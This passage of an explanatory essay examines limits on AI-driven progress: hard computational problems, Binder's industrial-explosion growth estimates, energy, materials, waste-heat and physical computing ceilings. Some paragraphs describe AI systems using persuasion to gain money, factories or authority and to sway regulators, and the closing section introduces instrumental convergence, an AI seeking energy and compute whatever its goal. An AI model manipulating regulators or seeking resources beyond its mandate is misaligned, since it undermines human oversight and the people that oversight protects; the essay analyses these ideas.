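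This difficulty is conjectured but not proven. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) note in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that no known algorithm solves the general problem in even 1.99999^n steps. But Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a restricted version of the problem takes exponential time. If a method needed only 2^√n steps, for example, the same year of compute could handle about 7,900 variables instead of 89, and a thousandfold increase in compute would add about 1,900.

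Most practical problems are also much easier than the worst case. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well with far less compute than the theoretical bounds suggest. A delivery company loses little if its routes are 2% longer than the shortest possible ones. Chess programs estimate which moves deserve attention instead of examining every line of play. In such cases, intelligence can replace a great deal of compute.

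Encryption is an exception, because its designers look for problems with no useful structure, and a nearly correct key doesn't decrypt anything. At 2^89 attempts a year, trying every possible 128-bit key would take about 550 billion years. An attacker would do better to look for a mistake in the software or to trick someone who has the key.

### An algorithm that saves 1.6%

A better algorithm can speed up a computation far more than better chips can. Sorting a billion items by comparing every item with every other takes around 10^18 steps, while a good sorting method takes about 3 × 10^10, some 30 million times fewer. But a major theoretical advance can save almost no computing time in practice.

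The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody found one with a smaller exponent. Computer scientists came to treat n² as a probable limit and used it to argue that many other problems were hard as well. Alman and Vassilevska Williams present an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered it and verified the main results with the proof-checking software Lean. For a billion numbers, the old step count divided by the new one is

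(10^9)^2 / (10^9)^1.9992 = 10^(9 × 0.0008) ≈ 1.017

The new algorithm therefore saves about 1.6% of the steps. Halving them would take a list of about 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. The 1.6% is probably an overestimate, because the exponents leave out constant factors, which could easily make the new algorithm slower on any list that fits in a computer.

The two computer scientists had tried similar approaches before without success, so Claude supplied something that leading experts had lacked. The same method gives faster algorithms for many related problems, including finding the shortest paths between all points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. Later work may lower these exponents further. For now, the discovery is stronger evidence that long-standing conjectures can be disproved than that disproving them will make computers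 more useful.

### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes their passage on power. On their view, we should judge AI's impact by looking at how technology has changed humanity's power so far.

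In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on what people can do. In chess, people cannot calculate enough, so computers easily overtake them. In writing, the limit lies in the task itself, and in medical research it is missing knowledge. He proposes that most tasks are not like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

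Even a slightly better forecaster could gain a lot. Researchers often score forecasts by their squared error, where lower is better. If the best attainable estimate for an event is 70%, a forecaster who gives that number scores 0.21 on average, barely better than the 0.22 for one who says 60%. But if a betting market also says 60%, a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs 60 cents and is worth 70 cents on average, an expected profit of about 17%. Someone who could make many such bets would grow rich, at least until the bets moved the prices.

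The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, accepts that some forecasting error can't be eliminated but sees no reason why humans should already be at the limit. In 1980 people might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. Researchers later found "superforecasters" who did, and then found ways of combining forecasts that did better still. The group also questions whether the need for experiments limits learning as much as Narayanan and Kapoor think. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because safety concerns limited how quickly they could gain experience, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months. An AI system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less experience. This is a good argument about driving, but no learner can work out a new drug's one-year effects from data that nobody has collected.

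An AI system could use persuasion to gain the use of other people's money, factories or authority. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies with superintelligent systems to use them to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor are partly right, because factories and authority still matter. The remaining dispute is over how easily intelligence can gain the use of them. Persuasion cannot supply missing knowledge. A system might persuade a regulator to approve rentosertib without waiting for Phase 3 results, and patients would get the drug years sooner, but neither the regulator nor the system would know whether it worked.

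## How fast automated industry could grow

Computation cannot replace drug plants, electrical transformers or mines, but factories can make transformers and the equipment for drug plants and mines. If AI systems could also run those factories, machines could build more machines without human labour. The very fast growth in physical production that would follow is called an industrial explosion.

### A workforce that factories can make

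Economists often describe a country's output with the formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. In rich countries α is about one third. If such a country had ten times as many machines but the same number of workers, its output would rise only by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, because most of the new machines would have nobody to run them. Raising and training a worker takes around twenty years, however much companies spend.

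Factories make robots and the chips that control them, so labor (L) could grow as fast as capital (K). Ten times as much of both gives ten times the output. As Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains, a producer with twice as much of every input can set up a second copy of what it already has.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect AI to speed up industrial growth in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for instance by talking untrained people through skilled jobs. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with roughly today's technology the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. Finally, microscopic machines build things molecule by molecule and might copy themselves in days or weeks.

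### An economy with two industries

The yearly doubling depends on the maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. A simple example is a robot-run economy with only factories and power stations. The factories make equipment for new factories or power stations. To make $100 of equipment a year, the economy needs $50 of equipment in its factories and $100 in the power stations that supply them. A tenth of all equipment wears out each year.

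This economy has $150 of equipment and makes another $100 of equipment a year. Replacing what wears out takes $15, which leaves $85 for growth. The growth rate is 85/150, or 0.57 a year, so the economy doubles in about 15 months without any new inventions.

If factories needed only half as much equipment, the total would fall to $125 and the growth rate would rise to 0.70. Halving the equipment in power stations would raise the rate to 0.90, because power stations hold more of the capital than factories do.

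### The same calculation for 398 industries

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of articles by Damon Binder, applies this method to the American economy. Binder is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The main data are the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the dollars of steel in a dollar's worth of cars. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. In all, the calculation covers 398 industries and about $34 trillion of capital, including roads and water systems. It finds the largest g for which

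x = U·x + W·x + g·K·x

Here x lists how much each industry produces. U·x is what the industries use up, such as the steel in cars, and W·x replaces worn-out capital. The last term, g·K·x, is the new capital that every industry needs to grow at the rate g, where K is now a table of the capital needed for each dollar of output. Only one mix of industries grows this fast, and it contains far more heavy industry than today's economy. Machinery makes up 17% of its output instead of 1%, and construction about 20% instead of 5%.

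If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year. Running plants around the clock, with stops for maintenance, raises it to 0.85. Binder then adds the cost of the robots and compute that replace workers, assuming $30,000 for a robot body and Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. A robot that works all year at $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of labour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. With these costs included, the central rate is 0.788 a year, or a doubling in under 11 months.

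That figure comes from the text as Binder revised it on 9 May 2026, when more realistic assumptions about robots and compute lowered the growth rates moderately. The revised article then brings in other constraints one after another:

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (free labour) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.79 | 11 months |
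| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The results do not depend much on the choice of country. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54.

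### Costlier robots, poorer ores and slower building

If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much compute, the central rate would fall to 0.46, or doubling every 18 months. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an article for general readers about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work humans do), Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not change the growth rate significantly. A drop of two fifths seems significant to me, although growth would still be very fast. Carlsmith's plausible range for the compute needed to match the brain also extends to 100 times the central estimate, well beyond the tenfold increase Binder tested.

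Faster growth would force miners to use worse deposits. When the share of metal in the ore halves, they must dig and crush twice as much rock per tonne of metal. The copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy with twice the capital would need about another 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that each tonne would then take 1.4 times as much mining capital. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming their own minerals, and extracting them would take 100 to 1,000 times the energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring long before ore grades fell that low. Metal depletion lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, mainly because a fast-growing economy needs mostly iron, which is plentiful.

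Oil would run short much sooner. The world has used about half of its 3.1 trillion recoverable barrels, and Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large would take another 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. There is enough coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy run on solar panels with four hours of batteries would grow at 0.45 a year at the costs projected for 2030, and one run on nuclear reactors at 0.50. Neither figure includes construction delays, and four hours of batteries would not last a night. The drop from 0.79 to 0.70 in the table therefore understates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth.

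Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In a simple model from Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, equipment makes a times its own value in new equipment each year, and the new equipment takes τ years to start working. The growth rate then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

because the equipment that starts work today comes from the smaller economy of τ years ago. If a is 0.8, a one-year delay cuts growth from 0.8 to 0.49. Doubling a raises it only to 0.75, and equipment 100 times as productive would raise it only to 3.2. An economy that wanted to double every few weeks would have to build much faster, however good its machines were.

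Binder's summary assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they wait about half the building time. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

People would also consume some of the output. A standard model of saving gives

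actual growth = (g − ρ) / η

where ρ is how heavily people discount the future and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 becomes 0.33, close to the last row of the table. The August article says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is roughly half the central rate, before depletion and delays. Half of 0.59 gives 28 months.

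Other changes would speed growth up. Robots don't need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Companies could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine's later years matter little when the economy doubles every year. Older methods might return if robot labour is nearly free. For example, a steel mill of 1947 used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel. Binder finds that the American economy's maximum self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced labour with capital. Combining such changes gives a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is less certain than the central rate, because it relies on old tables whose products are hard to compare with today's.

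### Why energy binds

The energy payback time of a power station or solar farm is the time it takes to produce as much energy as building it used. If the payback time is two years, an economy that relies on such stations cannot grow at a rate above 0.5 per year, even if nothing else limits its growth.

Binder calculates this kind of payback time for every industry, using the version of the model that leaves out offices and other capital for human workers. In an economy that runs on today's solar panels, electricity generation takes 1.57 years to pay back, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. Meeting the needs of all the other industries lowers the maximum to 0.48, compared with 1.15 for the same economy with fossil fuels. The next slowest industry that Binder lists, machine-tool making, pays back in 29 days. Faster factories would therefore do little to speed up growth in a solar economy unless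 panels also improved.

Today's solar panels take so much energy to make partly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder worked out what a minimal system might look like if each part had to last only one year. The panel is a plastic film that machines roll out over the ground and staple down. It weighs 100 grams per square metre and absorbs light with two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a type of crystal. Batteries store energy by turning rust into iron and supply electricity at night. Aluminium lines carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres.

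At today's manufacturing efficiencies, this system would take about 0.9 megajoules to make per watt of average output, so it would generate the energy used to make it in about 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. The factories that make the panels and batteries also take energy and time to build, so the energy system could double in about 16 days at best.

Nobody has built such a system. The best perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but the design needs them to work outdoors for a year at about 25%. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The estimate covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips, with their much longer supply chains, could hold growth back more. The estimate is good evidence that a payback time of a year and a half is not a physical limit, but it is weaker evidence that a whole economy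 could double in weeks.

### Materials for a much larger economy

The world now uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 18 terawatts. Binder estimates how much of each element the minimal solar system would need at larger scales. Reserves are the deposits that companies could mine profitably today, and dividing them by the amount needed per terawatt shows when they would run out:

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves used up at about |
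|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW |

Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, would run short first, before world energy use had doubled twice. Seawater contains far more iodine than any economy would need, though extracting it would cost more. A different perovskite could probably do without caesium. Nearly all the copper goes into the cables that collect the panels' current and the converters that raise its voltage. Covering all the world's land with panels would give about 6,000 terawatts and take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, roughly as much as geologists think all deposits contain, including undiscovered ones. The panels also last only a year, so even a grid that had stopped growing would have to recycle nearly all of these elements or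 mine the same amount again every year.

### Getting there from today's economy

The rates so far apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Suppose the two-industry economy starts with the same $150 of equipment but has $10 in factories and $140 in power stations. At first it can make only $20 of equipment a year, so it puts all its output into factories and lets some power stations wear out. After almost a year it has $64 in factories and $127 in power stations, which is the right balance, and it then grows at 0.57 a year. Its power stations take 2.4 years to double from the original $140, and then double every 15 months.

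The American economy has a similar problem, because it makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest route to the right mix while people keep consuming as much as they do today. It groups the economy into 71 industries to make the calculation manageable, which lowers the maximum rate from 0.79 to 0.71. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts low. Utilities, mainly electricity, take 2.4 years to double if plants run around the clock, and 4.3 years if they run as they do now. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

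With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, electricity takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. With a one-year delay and 30% reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year if plants run around the clock and there is no construction delay. All these times start from the day AI can do all the work, and Binder notes that investors might need time to react. Companies may also have built many robots and factories before that day, which would shorten these times.

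The size of the first investment matters less than one might expect. In a simpler model, total output doubles in about five years if Americans invest 13% of national income in an automated sector, about what they now spend on physical capital. If they invest only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years.

### Chips and tasks that resist automation

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that ASML makes only about 65 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines a year. Its suppliers also have limits, and AI that did all the engineering but had no robots would not remove those limits. If production doubled every year, ASML would have to make 2,080 machines a year after five years.

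Binder replies in a forum comment (as djbinder) that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. Data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix, but a cheap input can still be essential, and input-output tables average the most advanced chip plants with much simpler ones. Binder has not studied chips in detail and accepts that compute costs 1,000 times higher than assumed would slow growth substantially. The calculation shows that an automated economy could afford the chips it needs, but not that the chip industry could double its output every year.

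A larger gap is the assumption that AI and robots can do every job in production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution well below one, so the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines do tasks that make up 95% of costs, total output grows by the factor

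1 / (0.95/m + 0.05/h)

where m is the growth in the machines' tasks and h the growth in the tasks left to people. Even if m became infinite, output could rise only 20-fold unless people also did more.

Binder answers that people would do more of the tasks that machines can't do yet, because machines would free them from their other work. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it needed more workers. Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then. An industrial explosion also requires automation only in mining, construction, manufacturing and similar industries, so it doesn't matter here whether parents still want human babysitters. Binder's answer depends on people being able to move easily into the remaining jobs, but a shop assistant cannot quickly become a specialist in repairing lithography machines.

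Jones and Tonetti estimate how long automating the last tasks would take. If automation continues as it has across American business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive around 2060, when the last tasks holding it back are automated. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its data on which tasks machines took over in the past came from asking ChatGPT. It also extrapolates from earlier machines, none of which could learn a new job from instructions. Its forecasts are compatible with Binder's growth rates, because Binder's calculation starts after full automation and leaves open when, or whether, that will happen.

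### Demand, diminishing returns and regulation

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises earlier models that predicted growth of 30% a year or more. The simplest sets α, the exponent on capital, to exactly one once AI replaces labour. If α is only 0.9, ten times the capital gives 7.9 times the output, and output per unit of capital keeps falling as capital grows. A model by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu still gives explosive growth with α as low as 0.68, because new ideas make up for these diminishing returns. The paper questions whether ideas can keep doing so, citing evidence that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years.

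Binder's calculation needs no new ideas, so the evidence about research does not affect it. It assumes that doubling the number of factories doubles output, which means setting α to one. That is reasonable for copies of existing plants, as long as there are enough sites and inputs for them. Binder tests what happens when ore and fuel become harder to extract, but not when good sites become scarce or ports and roads become crowded.

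The Foundation for American Innovation also asks who would buy all these goods. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits to make more pizza, but eventually its customers want something else. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outgrow consumption and profits would collapse. This objection is weak in the short run, because factories buy most of their equipment from other factories, and Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, so after a decade or so, growth would continue only if someone wanted much more than that, such as states in an arms race, and such demand can't be predicted from the input-output tables.

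They also do not show what governments would allow. The faster estimates in Part 3 leave out all time spent waiting for permits. A slow but predictable permit process, like a long wait for equipment, might do little harm if builders applied early enough. A ban or a cap on building would do much more harm. Binder argues that bans would not last, because any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years, and the others would have to stop every country that did. The production data neither support nor refute this political forecast. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

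## The ceilings set by physics

An automated economy that kept doubling would eventually reach hard limits. The one that applies most directly to computer chips is the minimum heat they must give off when they erase information.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A bit of computer memory is in one of two states, 0 or 1. To erase it, the computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Physicists describe the number of states a system could be in, W, by its entropy, S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasure takes the bit from two possible states to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q released at absolute temperature T adds entropy of Q/T, which gives

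Q ≥ k × T × ln 2

Landauer's limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Converting this into FLOP requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume 8-bit numbers. An addition or multiplication takes in two of them and produces one, so it loses 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The ceiling is then about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They put today's chips at 10^13, so efficiency could improve three-millionfold, or by 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Starting from Sharma's working figure of 10^12 for real workloads, it could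 improve by 7.5 orders. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that the present kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold, so most of the improvement would need new technology.

A colder chip would need less energy to erase each bit, but on Earth a refrigerator would have to pump the heat out to room-temperature surroundings. Even an ideal refrigerator would use exactly as much energy as the colder chip saved. In deep space a cold computer could radiate its heat away directly, but a radiator at half the temperature gives off a sixteenth as much heat per square metre.

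### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd) describes an alternative, the Toffoli gate, which passes two inputs through unchanged and flips a third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Because the original inputs survive, the gate can run backwards. Such gates could be combined to perform any computation.

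A reversible computer preserves all its intermediate information, which fills up its memory. Landauer considered reversible computing a dead end for this reason, until Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a solution in 1973 (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state. This roughly doubles the number of steps. But if a calculation produces a billion intermediate bits and a 100-bit answer, the computer eventually has to erase only the 100 bits.

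Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that blank memory is itself a resource. A computer with an endless supply of it could record information while giving off almost no heat, but only because the energy to prepare the memory had been spent elsewhere. Removing errors also takes energy, at least k × T × ln 2 for each wrong bit.

Reversible logic, which avoids erasing information, could save energy long before chips get near Landauer's limit. Ordinary chips use about a million times the limit each time they switch, according to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing low-energy circuits. Adiabatic circuits save energy by moving electric charge gradually and recovering it afterwards. A gate in such a circuit loses the full switching energy when it erases information, rather than Landauer's much smaller minimum, so avoiding erasure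 saves much more energy.

The savings so far are modest. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Ice River, a test chip from the company Vaire, used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes computing with electron spins instead. With the losses assumed for an existing device, each gate would use about 100 times Landauer's limit at 4 kelvin, and a better device could go below the limit. Cooling the device to that temperature on Earth would multiply the energy used by 75, even with ideal refrigeration.

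Adiabatic circuits also waste less energy the more slowly they run. As a rough rule, cutting the waste to a tenth means running at a tenth of the speed, so doing the same work in the same time takes ten times as many chips. Chips already cost a developer about ten times as much per year as the electricity they use, so today the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity saved.

### A kilogram of matter

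Quantum mechanics limits the speed of a computer even if it erases nothing. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/(2E) to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The maximum speed is therefore

operations per second = 2E / (πħ)

Dividing a computer's energy among more parts does not increase its total speed, because each part then runs more slowly. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), which limits a one-kilogram computer to 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd calculates that this computer could store about 10^31 bits in a volume of one litre.

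Lloyd's hypothetical computer would have to turn all its matter into radiation at almost 600 million degrees, and he compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting those errors would take a power flow of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second. If one operation in a billion went wrong, clearing the errors at room temperature would release 29 gigawatts of heat. Errors and heat would therefore stop engineers long before the quantum speed limit did. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach these limits.

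### Total room for growth

Davidson and colleagues add up how far effective compute could grow from better software, more efficient chips and more energy:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 | 13 |
| Chip efficiency | About 6 | 19 |
| Energy captured on Earth | About 5 | 24 |
| The Sun's whole output | About 9 more | 33 |

The figure for energy on Earth combines two increases. They estimate that AI used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could rise about 100-fold, and solar power could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Binder estimates that panels covering all the world's land would capture only about 330 times present energy use. Using that estimate would lower the total by one order of magnitude.

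The software figure is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues start from the compute a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, about 10^24 FLOP. They compare it with 10^29 FLOP, their guess in early 2025 at the training compute of a future GPT-6, and assume that each computer operation is about as useful as one in the brain. Software that learned as efficiently as a person would then need five orders of magnitude less compute. They add 4 to 12 orders because people spend little of their lives in focused study, and because evolution searched blindly for brain designs that also had to meet biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, and the figure of 13 is the midpoint.

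Several of these steps could be off by orders of magnitude. Plausible values for the brain's processing speed could raise or lower the lifetime total by a factor of up to 100. The guess about GPT-6 was almost certainly too high, since a run of 10^29 FLOP would have occupied all the AI chips that existed in March 2026 for more than six months. Sharma puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With that figure, the first gap shrinks from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.5, and the range for software becomes 6.5 to 14.5 orders of magnitude.

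The added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are a judgement, because nobody has proved how few operations a machine needs to learn something. Even 6.5 orders would take more than 13 successive threefold improvements, but that figure is not a hard limit like Landauer's.

Physics therefore does not guarantee that AI progress will stop soon. But the distance to a ceiling does not show how fast progress will approach it. Growing by 24 orders of magnitude would take 24 years if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, and about 80 years if it doubled every year. Davidson and colleagues note that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached these limits.

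If all the energy people use went to computing at 10^12 FLOP per joule, it would support 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, a thousand times the peak speed of the world's AI chips in March 2026. Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not hold machine thinking back today. This is true of hard physical limits, but the number of chips is still a bottleneck. Using all this energy would take 20 billion H100-equivalents, and the world had 20 million.

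Training could also use up the spare energy quickly. Sharma calculates that if the largest training runs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, they will exceed any reasonable energy budget by the mid-2030s unless chips become much more efficient. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a single run in 2035 would use about 6,700 terawatt-hours, roughly a fifth of the electricity the world now uses in a year. If the runs grew tenfold a year, efficiency would have to approach Landauer's limit by 2035, even with 100 to 1,000 times as much energy for training.

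### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so for small changes

ΔT ≈ (T / 4) × (ΔP / P)

Earth radiates heat to space like an object at 255 kelvin, so warming it by 1°C takes about 1,900 terawatts of added heat, or 95 times humanity's present energy use of 20 terawatts. This figure leaves out feedbacks, such as the heat trapped by extra water vapour in warmer air. If feedbacks roughly triple the warming, as climate scientists' central estimates imply, about 600 terawatts would be enough. An industrial explosion that doubled energy use every year would pass both figures within seven years.

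Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. That would take about 22,000 times today's energy use, which they say 15% annual growth would reach in 67 years. But they apply data centres' recent growth rate to all the energy people use. If only data centres grew at that rate, starting from their actual share of about a quarter of one percent of energy use, it would take around 107 years. In either case, dangerous warming would give people a reason to stop decades earlier.

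Fusion, fission and fossil fuels add new heat, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight falls on pale ground that absorbs 70 watts and reflects 30. A panel in the same place might reflect only 10 watts, turn 20 into electricity and absorb 70 as heat. The electricity also becomes heat when someone uses it, so the total is 90 watts, 20 more than the bare ground absorbed. On dark ground that already absorbed 90 watts, the panel would have added nothing. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 50 watts to supply the same 20 watts of electricity.

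If people accepted no more than 1°C of warming from waste heat, fusion could supply at most 30 to 95 times today's energy use, far less than the 3,000 times that Davidson and colleagues allow for solar power. Electricity beamed down from orbit would also add new heat. Computers in orbit would avoid this by radiating their heat straight into space.

### The Sun and beyond

Collecting the Sun's whole output would take a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting it. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that machines could build one out of the planet Mercury in 31 years. The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the energy to launch material into orbit, where it would become more collectors. Each batch would take five years to process, and most of the planet would be dismantled in the last four years. The calculation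 accounts for energy and processing time but assumes there are always enough automated factories, so 31 years is probably too short.

After that, more energy has to come from other stars, and nothing can travel to them faster than light. A civilisation that starts spreading now can fill at most a sphere whose radius in light years equals the number of years elapsed, t. If stars are evenly spread, the energy within reach grows in proportion to t³. Its growth rate is 3/t, which falls every year, whereas exponential growth needs a constant rate.

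Growth of 3% a year would therefore have to slow once the sphere was 100 light years in radius. An economy that doubled every year would hit this limit at 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star. Even if the sphere expands at the speed of light, its volume takes another 260 years to double after the first 1,000 years, and another 260,000 after the first million. The Milky Way is a fairly thin disc, so a civilisation that had filled its thickness could spread only sideways, and its energy would then grow as t².

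The expansion of space also limits how far from Earth anything can reach. Galaxies billions of light years away are receding ever faster, and light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant ones. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those observable in principle.

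All the stars in that region together give off about 10^20 times as much power as the Sun, so they would add 20 orders of magnitude to the 33 in the table. The rest of the Milky Way would provide the first 11 of these, but reaching stars across it would take tens of thousands of years at light speed. Reaching half of the region's galaxies would take 30 billion years.

The number of galaxies within reach depends on the cube of the travel speed, so travelling at a tenth of the speed of light instead of close to it would cut the number to about a thousandth. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how many galaxies a probe could reach if it coasted after launch:

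| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million |
| 80% | 762 million |
| 99% | 4.1 billion |

These numbers are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies and because a coasting probe slows down as space expands. If each probe carried a 30-gram self-copying machine, launching two probes at each galaxy at 80% of light speed would take six hours of the Sun's output. With a 500-tonne machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg take as an upper limit, it would take 11,400 years of that output. Energy would therefore be a smaller obstacle than building such a machine and keeping it working through a journey of millions or billions of years.

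About three galaxies become unreachable every year, but this is only one part in five billion of the affectable universe. Ord argues that a civilisation could wait a million years and lose just 0.02% of it, so a delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by more than that. These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped, far more galaxies could come within reach, but the speed of light would still limit how quickly anyone could reach them.

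## Why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources

Physics would allow a civilisation to use vastly more energy than people use today, but an AI system would try to obtain that energy only if doing so served one of its goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Most people, for example, want money mainly as an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. An AI system might want energy, materials and compute as instrumental goals whether its developers had built it to cure diseases or to count grains of sand.

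### The argument, premise by premise

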